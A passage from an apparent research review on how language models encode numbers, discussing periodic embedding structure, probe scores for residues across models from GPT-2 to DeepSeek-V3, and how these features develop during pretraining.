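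The theory only partly applies to numbers. Karkada and colleagues group the number line with historical years, as a sequence with two ends rather than a circle. With an exponential fall-off, the number line would form a smooth curve with weak ripples. That could explain how a model represents the size of a number, but the spectrum would decline steadily, with no peak at period 10.

A different fall-off in co-occurrence could produce a peak at period 10. In the general form of the theory, the Fourier transform of the fall-off determines the strength of each wave. If numbers ten apart co-occurred more often than numbers nine or eleven apart, the transform would peak at period 10, and so would the embeddings, apart from complications at the two ends of the range. This pattern is plausible because text contains lists of round numbers and years a decade apart, but Karkada and colleagues do not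 measure it. Fu and colleagues' word2vec and PPMI vectors carry some information about last digits, with κ just under 30%, so co-occurrence counts contain part of the signal, whatever the exact form of the regularity.

The formula for M also helps explain why spikes and separability respond differently to altered text. Dividing by P(i) · P(j) removes the effect of frequency. In the redrawn text, every number is equally likely, relative to its frequency, to occur near any given word or other number. All numbers then have the same row in the table, so co-occurrence contains no information that would help a model separate one residue from another. The remaining spikes come from the frequencies, which M leaves out.

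Karkada and colleagues tried an alteration similar to Isolate-1, erasing all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia table. The months still formed a circle in the 1,000-dimensional vectors for the table's 25,000 words. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, and together they determine each month's position. In the theory, the eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing the few entries for pairs of months has little effect.

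When numbers cannot interact, κ falls from 85.4% to 45.0%, a larger drop than months show. This suggests that the words around a number predict its last digit less reliably than seasonal words predict a month. The comparison is tentative because the two experiments used different models and measures.

### Number frequency and the number line

There is also evidence that frequency affects how models represent the size of numbers. In the workshop paper *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues counted how often each integer from 0 to 10,000 appears in four pretraining corpora. They summarised each corpus with a power law, in which the count of a number N is proportional to N raised to the power α. With α = −1, numbers ten times as large occur a tenth as often, and a more negative α means large numbers are rarer still.

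They then took hidden states for numerical prompts from nine base models trained on these corpora and projected them onto a line. A second quantity, β, describes how evenly the numbers are spaced along the line, and a smaller β means more compressed spacing. Models with less compressed spacing were better at judging which of two numbers is larger. Models trained on corpora in which frequency declines more gently tended to have less compressed spacing.

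Awad and colleagues call this evidence correlational. The four corpora provide only four values of α and may differ in other ways that affect numbers. The study also concerns magnitude, not periods. A model could space its numbers more evenly without making their last digits any easier to read, so the finding cannot explain the peaks at 2, 5 and 10 or the results of the altered runs.

*Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) also reports a correlation with frequency. It measured how much a model's vectors for each of 26 numbers of different sizes varied. In three models, this variation correlated strongly with the logarithm of the number's frequency (0.83 to 0.85). Small numbers are generally more frequent, so a simple correlation cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of size.

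### Fine-tuning on addition

To test whether separable residues are useful, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their pretrained networks on addition, once with 6-digit and once with 9-digit numbers. The first network had been pretrained on the original text and the second on text with redrawn numbers. The first network improved much faster on both tasks, as measured on 5,000 evaluation problems. They conclude that better spectral and geometric convergence could lead to better performance. Their measurements make the spectral part unlikely, because the two networks had nearly identical spectra before fine-tuning.

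Separability is a possible explanation, but the networks also differ in many other ways. Redrawing the numbers turned every worked sum, date range and numbered list in the text into nonsense. The network trained on the original text may have learned some addition from educational pages, along with the order and size of numbers. Numbers never helped the network trained on the altered text to predict anything, so it probably learned to ignore them in all its layers. It would have to unlearn this before it could add, even with perfectly separable embeddings.

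Comparing the networks with intermediate scores would be more informative. The Isolate-1 network, for example, had access to correct numbers in their normal context but could not connect the operands of a sum with each other or with the answer. If it also learned addition much faster than the network trained on redrawn numbers, training on worked sums could not be the reason. Copying only the embeddings into otherwise randomly initialized networks, as Zhou and colleagues did with GPT-2-small, would separate the embeddings' contribution from that of the other layers.

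## Changes over the course of pretraining

Fu and colleagues measured the number embeddings of a 300-million-parameter Transformer at successive checkpoints as it trained on unaltered text with Muon. Harmonic power and probe accuracy for periods 2, 5 and 10 both rise smoothly from the start. Nobody appears to have published such a curve for any other language model, so the claim that periodic number features sharpen gradually during pretraining is based on this one run.

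### One run with smooth curves

The run processed 9.4 billion tokens in roughly 17,900 weight updates, or steps, of about 524,000 tokens each. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, rose to its peak over the first 500 steps and then fell on a cosine schedule to a tenth of the peak. Fu and colleagues plot the curves but do not tabulate intermediate values or state the interval between checkpoints.

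They attribute the smooth rise to the variety of the text, which keeps presenting numbers in new contexts rather than the fixed set of examples that a network memorises in grokking. This is plausible, but in Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network, test accuracy jumped without a jump in the periodic features behind it. The embeddings could therefore change smoothly even if what the network can do with them changes suddenly.

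The curve for harmonic power is also harder to interpret than the one for probe accuracy. Φ(T) is not zero in an untrained network. Random embeddings have about the same power at every frequency, and 9 of the 999 frequencies above zero are harmonics of period 10, so Φ(10) starts at about 0.9% of the total. It also depends on the length of the vectors. If every embedding doubled in length, Φ(T) would quadruple although the pattern had not changed. Dividing by the median removes this effect from the spectra, but the definition of Φ(T) has no such correction. If the curve follows the definition, some of the rise may only reflect longer vectors. A better quantity to track would be

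share(T) = Φ(T) / (total power at all frequencies except 0)

which is the fraction of the embeddings' variance that lies between the residue classes. In a random table it is about 0.1% for T = 2, 0.4% for T = 5 and 0.9% for T = 10, and it doesn't change when all vectors grow by the same factor.

The three power curves are also not independent evidence, because Φ(10) includes Φ(2) and Φ(5). It would rise even if only the waves with periods 2, 2.5 and 5 grew stronger.

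### Public checkpoints

Researchers could repeat the measurement without training new models, since several groups have released checkpoints saved during training. They could use these checkpoints to trace when the features found in finished models first appeared. Gould and colleagues found last-digit features in Pythia-1.4B. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports wave-like number embeddings in OLMo 2, a family of open models.

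The public checkpoint series differ in how well they cover the beginning of training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses Pythia checkpoints from steps 0 and 1, then at each doubling up to step 512, and then from step 1,000 onwards. A Pythia step covers about 2 million tokens, so the checkpoints up to step 512 cover the first billion tokens in detail. The early-training series of OLMo 2 1B is much coarser over this period. According to *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), it has 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps, over about 76 billion tokens. The first checkpoint after the random start comes at about 2.1 billion tokens, by which point the run by Fu and colleagues was more than a fifth complete.

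The closest existing work on public checkpoints concerns words. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, compared distances between word embeddings with human ratings of word similarity, using 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. In Pythia, the correlation came close to its final level within 10,000 steps. That is early in a run of 143,000 steps, but it amounts to about 20 billion tokens, twice as many as Fu and colleagues used in total.

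Papadimitriou and Prince also found that the embeddings of frequent words settle first, while those of rare words keep traces of their random starting values. If numbers behave the same way, this could explain a gradual rise in κ. The remaining randomness in the rarer numbers would add scatter within each residue class, and the scatter would shrink as more numbers settled. Because some numbers occur in text much more often than others, they might settle at very different times, so each number could settle fairly quickly while the average over all thousand rose smoothly. Measuring probe accuracy separately for frequent and rare numbers at each checkpoint would show whether this happens.

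Unlike the network of Fu and colleagues, Pythia and OLMo have separate tables for input and output embeddings, and training changes the two differently. A token's input vector receives a training signal only from batches in which the token occurs, while its output vector receives one from every prediction. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each prediction pulls the correct token's output vector towards the hidden state and pushes the output vectors of all other tokens away. A number's frequency therefore directly affects its output vector, so spikes that come from frequency should appear first in the output table, and perhaps later or more weakly in the input table. In a network with tied embeddings, both signals act on the same vector and no measurement can separate them.

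*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that neurons implementing simple arithmetic rules, such as responding to an even operand, accumulate gradually in Pythia-6.9B between steps 23,000 and 143,000. Models seem to learn addition well after their number embeddings become readable. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) reports that after 57,000 steps, or more than 100 billion tokens, Pythia-12B solved only 37% of problems that require adding and subtracting within 5. Fu and colleagues could read most last digits from their much smaller network after less than a tenth as many tokens. The comparison is loose because the networks, texts and measures all differ.

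### Frequency before context

Research on how predictions change during training suggests an order in which the two kinds of periodic structure should appear. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the probability each model gave to a word with the word's overall frequency and with its n-gram probability (its probability given the preceding n − 1 words). Early in training, the predictions mostly follow frequency. They then move towards two-word patterns and on to longer ones, up to five words, the longest tested. The order was the same in Transformers and in two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV.

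In the runs on altered text, number frequency alone produced spikes, but residues became readable only with context. A network that learns frequencies first should therefore go through an early stage in which it resembles the one trained on redrawn numbers, with visible spikes but a residue probe at chance. After that, the spikes and the probe's accuracy should rise together, because the co-occurrence patterns that make residues readable also tend to move the class averages apart, which adds harmonic power.

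The curves of Fu and colleagues don't show either quantity leading the other, but they may be too coarse to reveal a lead. In all but the two smallest models that Michaelov and colleagues tested, frequency, five-word patterns and similarity in meaning to the context together explained at least half of the variation in predictions at every checkpoint after step 32. The fit was best when the influence of frequency peaked. Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 models of their own with the same batch size as Fu and colleagues, 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The phases were visible in these models within 4,000 steps, less than a quarter of the length of the run by Fu and colleagues. If Fu and colleagues had saved, say, 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, the first would have come at about step 900, and a frequency stage of a few hundred steps would not have appeared in the plot. The two quantities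 also have separate vertical axes, which makes a small lead easy to miss.

The prediction could also be wrong. Michaelov and colleagues studied the probabilities of ordinary words, not the embeddings of numbers, and the two may change at different times. Papadimitriou and Prince found that words of similar frequency keep moving closer together throughout training, long after the structure related to meaning has stabilised. A model could therefore use frequency in its predictions almost immediately, through a single direction of the embedding space, while most of the geometry adjusts later. Spikes might then also grow slowly, hidden at first by the random initial values.

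The 18 models of Michaelov and colleagues would be good for testing which measure leaves its starting level first, because each has 73 checkpoints within its 4,000 steps. They comprise six random seeds for each of three architectures, so the order could be checked against chance variation. Two billion tokens may be too few to produce a high κ, but this test doesn't require one.

If Fu and colleagues kept early checkpoints, they could run another test on networks they have already trained. The curve of harmonic power in the network trained on redrawn numbers would show how quickly frequency alone produces spikes. If harmonic power in the network trained on the original text followed the same curve for the first few hundred steps, then rose above it while κ began to climb, that would strongly support the predicted order.

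### Tokens, updates and the learning rate

It is tempting to read the horizontal axis of such a plot as an amount of data and to conclude that a network needs so many billion tokens before the last digit becomes readable. But the number of updates grows along with the number of tokens, and the learning rate changes as well. With the usual form of the cosine schedule, the learning rate at step t, after the 500 warm-up steps of a run of S steps, is

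η(t) = η(max) · [0.1 + 0.45 · (1 + cos(π(t − 500)/(S − 500)))]

For the run by Fu and colleagues, this gives:

| Tokens seen | Updates | Learning rate, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2.35 billion | 4,500 | 89% |
| 4.7 billion | 9,000 | 57% |
| 7.05 billion | 13,400 | 24% |
| 9.4 billion | 17,900 | 10% |

The checkpoint at 4.7 billion tokens differs from a network trained on only 4.7 billion tokens, because its learning rate is still 57% of the peak, while the shorter run's would have decayed to 10%. At the higher rate, each batch moves the embeddings considerably, and some of that movement is noise that smaller steps would average out. The checkpoint would then have a lower κ than the finished shorter run, and the curve would overstate how much text is needed to reach a given κ. For the same reason, a rise in κ towards the end of training could come from the falling learning rate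 as much as from the additional text.

Two findings from other models suggest that the number of tokens seen is a poor measure of progress through early training. Michaelov and colleagues compared Pythia, trained on about 2 million tokens per step, with models trained on about half a million. If the phases depended only on tokens, the second group would have needed four times as many steps to reach them, but it generally needed fewer. The groups also differed in their training text and settings, so this does not establish that the number of updates determines the timing. Model size also has no consistent effect on the timing. Larger Pythia models tend to enter the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the smaller of two GPT-2 sizes entered them earlier.

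The other finding comes from an experiment in which He and colleagues trained three 31-million-parameter models from the same starting weights on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. The models differed only in the learning rate of the output embeddings, which was a quarter of the standard value, the standard value or four times the standard value. With a higher rate, the output embeddings developed earlier, while the final loss hardly changed. Each learning rate was tested in only one run, and the tasks included comparing two numbers but not reading residues. Still, the experiment shows that structure in an embedding table can develop earlier or later even when the data stay the same.

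He and colleagues found that the main reorganisation of the output embeddings in the larger Pythia models took place between steps 512 and 1,600. If the timing depends on the number of updates, the corresponding period in the run by Fu and colleagues would span the same steps, within the first tenth of training. If it depends on the number of tokens, the period would run from about step 2,000 to step 6,400. A single curve over checkpoints is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

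The curve shows that 9.4 billion tokens are enough to reach a κ of 85.4% in this set-up, which puts an upper bound on the amount of data needed. Its smooth shape also makes it unlikely that the features depend on a late event in the run. Detecting a threshold in the amount of data would require separate runs of different lengths, each with its own complete learning rate decay, and preferably with several seeds.

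Even those runs would not separate the effect of more training from the effect of more text, because a longer run has more of both. Fu and colleagues went through their text once, so every additional update also brought new text. A further experiment could keep the 17,900 updates and the learning-rate schedule but draw the batches from a tenth of the text, repeated ten times. If κ for the last digit stayed near 85%, the network would have needed the training time but not the full variety of the text. If κ fell sharply, the amount of distinct text would matter in itself.

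## Comparing models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters

The broadest evidence on model size comes from eight finished models that different groups built in different ways, ranging from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. Fu and colleagues ran their linear probe on all eight and recovered the residues mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from each. The probe's accuracy on other residues, especially mod 3, varies a great deal between models but is not consistently higher for larger ones. Several developers have trained one design in several sizes, but nobody appears to have compared how readable number residues are across those sizes.

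### Probe scores for eight released models

The probe uses the embeddings of all numbers below 1,000 that have their own token, so the set of numbers depends on the tokenizer. Mamba-2.8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B are recurrent networks that use the design before Mamba-2. The other six models are Transformers. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The scores are κ in percent, where 0 is chance.

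| Model | Parameters | Numbers tested | mod 2 | mod 5 | mod 10 | mod 3 | mod 4 | mod 7 | mod 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 819 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | −3.5 | 64.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3B | 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 34.3 | 95.7 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 819 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | −10.4 | 77.6 | −12.8 | −8.7 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8B | 877 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
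| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2B | 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 73.7 | 98.8 | −10.1 | −1.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7B | 999 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 48.5 | 84.0 | −8.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 1,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 82.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

The probe on GPT-2, the smallest model, gets the last digit wrong for about one of the 819 numbers, the parity for two or three, and the residue mod 5 for about ten. DeepSeek-V3 has 5,400 times as many parameters but can hardly improve on these scores. The periodic features might become sharper in larger models, but κ is already too close to its maximum to show this. Researchers could use measures that do not reach a ceiling so soon, such as the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, or the number of training examples a probe needs to reach a given score.

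Parameter count predicts κ poorly even where κ has room to vary. The Transformer that Fu and colleagues trained on web text is more than twice the size of GPT-2 but scored lower, reaching 63.5% for mod 5 and 85.4% for the last digit. The two models also differ in training text, tokenizer and length of training, any of which could explain GPT-2's better scores.

### Residues that depend on several digits

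The last digit alone determines a number's residues mod 2, 5 and 10. The residue mod 4 depends on the last two digits, and for numbers below 1,000 the residues mod 3, 7, 8 and 9 depend on all three. For 3 and 9 one can add up the digits. For 7, a number with the digits h, t and u satisfies

100h + 10t + u ≡ 2h + 3t + u (mod 7)

so 345 has the same residue as 6 + 12 + 5 = 23, which is 2.

A linear probe cannot do this kind of calculation if an embedding represents each digit separately. For mod 3, 34 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits have a sum divisible by 3, and 33 leave each of the other two remainders. So the three remainders are almost equally common whatever the first digit is, and the same is true for the other two digits. The average embeddings for the three remainders are therefore nearly the same, and a fitted probe does little better than guessing. A linear probe can read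 mod 3 only if the embedding has a feature that combines the digits, such as a wave of period 3.

Separate digits are slightly more useful for mod 4. An even number with an even tens digit is divisible by 4 if it ends in 0, 4 or 8, but not if it ends in 2 or 6. Guessing from the parities of the last two digits is therefore right in three of five cases, and similar rules hold for the other combinations. A probe using only the separate digits would reach 60% accuracy, or a κ of about 47%. All eight models exceed this, so even the smallest must combine the last two digits to some extent.

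A failed linear probe does not mean that the information is missing, since a non-linear probe could itself compute residues from separate digits. Fu and colleagues ran non-linear probes on the networks they trained, but reported only linear ones for the released models.

Many of the scores for mod 7 and mod 9 are well below zero. GPT-2 XL's −12.8% for mod 7 corresponds to an accuracy of about 3%, compared with 14% for guessing. With 819 numbers, sampling error is only about 1.4 points on the κ scale, too small to explain this. A likely reason is that the probe labels a held-out number like the training numbers with the most similar embeddings. Those are probably numbers close in size, such as n + 1, or numbers that share digits with n, such as n + 10 and n + 100. None of these three has the same residue as n mod 3, 7 or 9, but n + 10 and n + 100 both have the same residue as n mod 2, 5 and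 10.

Because of this effect, a model with a faint wave of period 3 might still score at or below zero, so the scores make the boundary between models with and without the feature look clearer than it is.

### Does size explain the differences?

Fu and colleagues write that results for moduli sharing no factor with 10 stay mostly at chance. That matches the results for mod 7, but six of the eight models score well above chance for mod 3. In their discussion, they say that these residues become readable as scale grows or in newer models, which leaves open whether scale or newness matters.

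The Llama models provide the strongest evidence that larger models represent the residue mod 3 better. The probe correctly identifies it for 56% of numbers in the 1B model, 82% in the 3B model and nearly all in the 8B model. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between parameter count and κ for mod 3 is 0.71. This falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level, even if the models are treated as independent, which they are not.

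The other comparisons fit an explanation based on size less well. Mamba-2.8B reaches 99.4% for mod 3, while Falcon-Mamba-7B reaches 48.5% with the same basic design and more than twice the parameters. Mamba-2.8B also scores 26 points higher than the slightly larger Llama-3.2-3B. Size therefore cannot be the only cause, and 3 billion parameters are enough to make the residue readable.

Within Llama, the mod 4 score even goes against the trend, falling from 98.8% in the 3B model to 82.0% in the 8B model. The probe gets about 135 of the 1,000 numbers wrong for the 8B model, compared with 9 for the 3B model. Yet the 8B model has the best mod 3 score of all eight models, so whatever makes one residue easier to read does not necessarily help with another.

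The cleanest comparison is between GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL, which share a tokenizer and training text. GPT-2 XL has about twelve times as many parameters, yet its mod 3 score remains at or below chance, and the scores for mod 2, 5 and 10 differ by half a point at most. Mod 4 is the exception, rising from 64.5% to 77.6%. This difference is several times the probe's sampling error, so the larger model's embeddings seem to combine the last two digits better. However, the comparison uses only one training run per model, and another random seed might have changed the score by a similar amount.

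Only DeepSeek-V3 provides clear evidence of encoding mod 7 and mod 9. Mamba-2.8B's κ of 30.6% for mod 9 is close to the 25% it would get by knowing the residue mod 3 and guessing among the three residues mod 9 that fit. DeepSeek-V3 also scores much higher on mod 8, with 95.4% against 29.9% to 54.5% for the others. Mod 8 is hard for those models even though 8 divides 1,000, so a shared factor with 10 cannot be what separates the easy residues from the hard ones. DeepSeek-V3's embeddings seem to combine all three digits in a way that the others do not. Its size is one possible reason, but with a single model, the effect of size cannot be separated from the effects of training text, design or training method.

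### The small Llama models come from a larger one

The three Llama models are not independent examples of learning numbers from text because Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, according to its announcement of the two smaller models, *Llama 3.2* (2024). Meta removed parts of the larger network in one step and adjusted the remaining weights to preserve as much of its performance as possible.

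Meta then trained the pruned networks further with distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The targets were logits from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. In ordinary pretraining, when a text continues with 47, the target identifies only 47 as the right token. A larger model's logits also show how plausible 37, 48 and every other number would have been. A small model can therefore learn which numbers are interchangeable in a given context from these logits as well as from the text.

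This changes how to interpret the rise from 34.3% to 99.8%. Fu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, which is closely related to Llama 3.1 8B, the later model that Meta pruned. If Llama 3.1 8B also has a readable residue mod 3, the 1B model's low score may reflect how much of that structure pruning destroyed and later training failed to restore. The score would then be a result of compression, and a 1B model trained from random weights might score higher or lower. The small models could also have inherited the features behind their near-perfect scores for mod 2, 5 and 10, so those scores add little to the evidence that small networks learn these features on their own.

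Inheritance explains the mod 4 result less easily, because both small models score higher than Llama-3-8B. Either Llama 3.1 8B also scores higher than its predecessor, or the training after pruning improved the feature. Probing Llama 3.1 8B would show which, and would require training only the probe.

### Text, embedding width and the set of numbers

The amount of training text varies greatly among these models. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the model card for both small Llama models, reports up to 9 trillion tokens, nearly a thousand times the 9.4 billion that Fu and colleagues used for their 300-million-parameter networks. The kind of text also matters. For example, a corpus with more mathematics or code could contain more examples where distinguishing multiples of 3 is useful. Fu and colleagues list parameter counts for the eight models but not the amount or composition of their training text,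 so their comparison cannot separate the effects of model size from those of the text.

For an embedding, a model's width is a more relevant measure of size than its parameter count. A number's embedding has as many coordinates as the model is wide, and width grows much more slowly than the total number of parameters. In EleutherAI's Pythia family, He and colleagues give widths of 768, 2,048 and 4,096 for the models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The largest has 43 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only about five times as many coordinates for each number.

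Wider embeddings give a model more directions in which to keep a period-3 wave separate from everything else, but they also make it easier for the probe to fit accidental patterns in the same few hundred numbers. Reducing all embeddings to the same number of dimensions before probing could control for this, but the usual method, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, could discard a weak wave.

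The length of the embeddings could also affect the scores. Standard implementations of logistic regression penalise large weights, and a probe needs larger weights to separate short vectors than long ones. Without rescaling, two models with the same geometry could therefore get different scores. This penalty cannot easily explain why Llama-3-8B does well on mod 3 but much worse on mod 4, but it could contribute to smaller differences between models.

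Finally, the numbers that the probe classifies vary between models. GPT-2 has single tokens for only 298 of the 479 numbers from 521 to 999. Its tokenizer tends to give frequent strings their own tokens, so the missing numbers are probably rare ones, which a model would have learned less well. Leaving them out may inflate GPT-2's score. The residue classes are also unequal, because round numbers are more likely to have a token. But even if all 100 multiples of 10 have one, always guessing 0 as the last digit would give a κ of only 2.5%. Restricting the probe to the numbers that all eight tokenizers keep whole would remove both problems.

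### Numbers that span several tokens

Fu and colleagues also probed numbers up to 999,999, which most of these tokenizers split into several tokens. They probed the last token's hidden state from a middle layer, and tested every model except DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | mod 7 | mod 10 | mod 100 | mod 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −1.2 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.1 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 88.4 |
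| GPT-2 XL | −1.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.2 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 92.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | −0.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.5 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 92.1 |

They call this a harder test, because the last token does not determine the whole number and the model has to carry information from one token to the next. That is true of the number itself but not of every residue. The last token always contains the last digit, so it determines the residues mod 2, 5 and 10 under any tokenizer. For mod 100 and mod 1000, the answer depends on how the tokenizer splits the number. Llama 3 cuts chunks of three digits from the left:

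| Length | Example | Tokens | The last token determines the residue | Share of numbers up to 999,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 2249 | 224 and 9 | mod 10 | 0.9% |
| 5 digits | 21645 | 216 and 45 | mod 100 | 9% |
| 6 digits | 418765 | 418 and 765 | mod 1000 | 90% |

If the test numbers were a uniform sample of this range, nine out of ten would have six digits. A probe that knew only the last token and guessed any missing digits would reach a κ of about 91% for mod 1000. The Llama models scored between 88.4% and 92.1%, so these results are only weak evidence that Llama's hidden states combine information from several tokens. A sample with equal numbers of each length would be more informative.

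GPT-2's results are better evidence, because its tokenizer splits long numbers irregularly. It has no token for 181 of the 1,000 possible three-digit endings, so numbers with those endings must end in a shorter token, apart from those covered by a few longer tokens, such as the ones for years. If endings were evenly distributed, the last token alone would allow a κ of at most about 84% for mod 1000. The model reached 98.1%, so it must also use digits from earlier tokens. GPT-2, the smallest model, outscores Llama-3-8B on mod 1000, but the two faced different tasks, so the difference isn't evidence about the effect of size.

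Mod 7 is a real test of combining tokens, and all seven models fail it. Suppose that Llama 3 splits a six-digit number n into a and b. Since 1,001 is a multiple of 7,

n = 1000a + b ≡ b − a (mod 7)

A model could compute this from the residues of a and b, but the probes found almost no trace of those residues in the embeddings of these seven models. DeepSeek-V3's embeddings do contain them, so it would be the interesting model to test. Mod 3 is also worth testing, because the same number satisfies n ≡ a + b (mod 3), and each part's residue mod 3 can be read almost perfectly from Llama-3-8B. A high score would show that the model adds the two residues, and could not come from the last token alone.

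Another approach is to probe for the earlier tokens directly. Štefánik and colleagues place numbers of two to six tokens in news text and try to recover every token from the last token's hidden state. A probe that recovers the earlier tokens cannot be relying only on the identity of the last one.

### Designing a fair test of size

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need models from one family that share a corpus, an order of training examples and a tokenizer. They need enough sizes to reveal a trend, and several random seeds at each size to show how much κ varies by chance. Every model should start from random weights, which excludes families made by pruning or distillation.

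Pythia meets most of these conditions. Its models share a tokenizer, as He and colleagues note. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that the 160M and 410M versions were both trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public corpus. Their tokenizer represents many three-digit numbers as single tokens, so the embedding probe applies directly.

Gould and colleagues found ten last-digit features in Pythia-1.4B and the same kind of structure in Pythia-2.8B and a medium-sized GPT-2. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's vectors down into a small number of active features, and did not adjust the autoencoders' settings for the additional models. Their plots show that the structure exists at both Pythia sizes, but not whether it is sharper at one of them. Probing every Pythia size for residues modulo 2 through 10 would be a modest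 extension. The results for mod 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9 would be the most informative, because mod 2, 5 and 10 may already be at their ceiling in the smallest models.

Alibaba's Qwen3 also comes in many sizes but may be unsuitable for this probe. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that the earlier Qwen2.5-7B splits 10 into 1 and 0. If Qwen3 also splits numbers into digits, it has only ten number embeddings, and researchers would have to use hidden states instead. The last digit would be trivial to recover from these because it is the last token, but the other residues would still be informative.

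*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) compares Qwen3 models of different sizes on another kind of quantity, elapsed time in a text. Its documents switch between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. Linear probes on middle-layer hidden states recovered how many sentences had passed since each kind of switch. Across five models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tested with the same documents and procedure, the results showed no steady trend with size. For example, the share of variation that the two counts do not explain separately stayed between 12.1% and 15.9%, and its rank correlation with size was 0.10.

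The counts in these documents come from the context, not from a token's embedding, so the result is not a basis for predicting what would happen to number residues. It is more useful for designing experiments. With one model at each of five sizes, even a rank correlation of 0.9 would fail the usual 5% significance test, and only a perfect ordering would pass. There are only three Llama models, so if size had no effect on mod 3, their scores would still increase with size by chance one time in six.

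## Agreement across model families and the exception of OLMo 2 32B

Most pretrained models with a token for every number up to 999 embed these numbers so regularly that a probe can identify a number it was not trained on from its embedding alone. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built such a probe from sine and cosine waves and tested it on models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The probe was nearly always right, except on OLMo 2 32B. That model's number embeddings show little of the wave pattern, yet it gets only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong.

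### Naming a number the probe has not seen

Reading a number's exact value is harder than reading its residue, because a model has only one embedding for each number. An ordinary classifier learns separate weights for every class, so if 42 is missing from its training set, it has no useful weights for 42. Kadlčík and colleagues' probe avoids this problem by describing every possible answer with waves.

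To decode the embedding e(n), the probe first multiplies it by a learned matrix, W_in, which reduces it to 100 values. For each candidate m from 0 to 999, it then takes a fixed list s(m) of sines and cosines evaluated at m, and a second learned matrix, W_out, converts this list into 100 values as well. The candidate's score is the dot product of the two results:

score(m) = (W_out s(m)) · (W_in e(n))

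The probe's answer is the candidate with the highest score.

Since s(m) comes from a formula, the probe can score the number 42 without having trained on it. For example, if ten digits are evenly spaced on a circle, s(m) can be (cos(2πm/10), sin(2πm/10)). If training produces matrices that leave both inputs unchanged, the score is cos(2π(n − m)/10), which is highest at m = n. This works for the digit 7 even if the probe trained only on the other nine. A single wave is enough to identify ten digits, and waves of many different periods can identify a thousand numbers.

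Kadlčík and colleagues used 20-fold cross-validation, which sets aside 50 of the 1,000 numbers for testing in each round. They also kept some numbers separate to decide when to stop training. The probe chose only among the training numbers during training but among all 1,000 during testing, so a random guess in the test had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

A probe with this many adjustable weights might find order where there is none, so they also ran two controls. In one, they replaced the embeddings with random vectors. In the other, they kept the real embeddings but shuffled them among the numbers, which changes only which number each vector represents. The probe's accuracy was 0 in both cases, so its success on the real embeddings depends on a regular relation between numbers and vectors.

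In Llama 3 1B, the probe missed only 0, 4, 977 and 999, an accuracy of 99.6%. A number's exact value determines its residues, so this probe also gives the correct residue mod 7 for at least 99.6% of numbers. The embeddings therefore contain this information, and Fu and colleagues' linear probe scored below chance on the same residues in the same model because of the probe's own limits.

The sinusoidal probe consistently beat three alternatives. One described the candidates by their binary digits, so that 47 became 101111. The other two were regressions, which predicted either the number itself or its logarithm from the embedding and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. Kadlčík and colleagues argue that the regressions' weaker results contradict earlier findings that models encode numbers linearly, but the test is too strict to show this. A regression has to land within half a unit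 of the right answer on a scale of 0 to 999, so an embedding could contain a clear linear component for magnitude, as in the helix Kantamneni and Tegmark described, and still fail the test for most numbers.

A high score is not specific evidence for periods 2, 5 and 10 either, because the probe can combine waves of many periods. If the embeddings lay on a smooth curve with very little scatter, slow waves alone could identify each number. The evidence for a regular mixture of waves comes from the spectra, where a few frequencies stand out in most of the models.

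### Accurate arithmetic without visible waves

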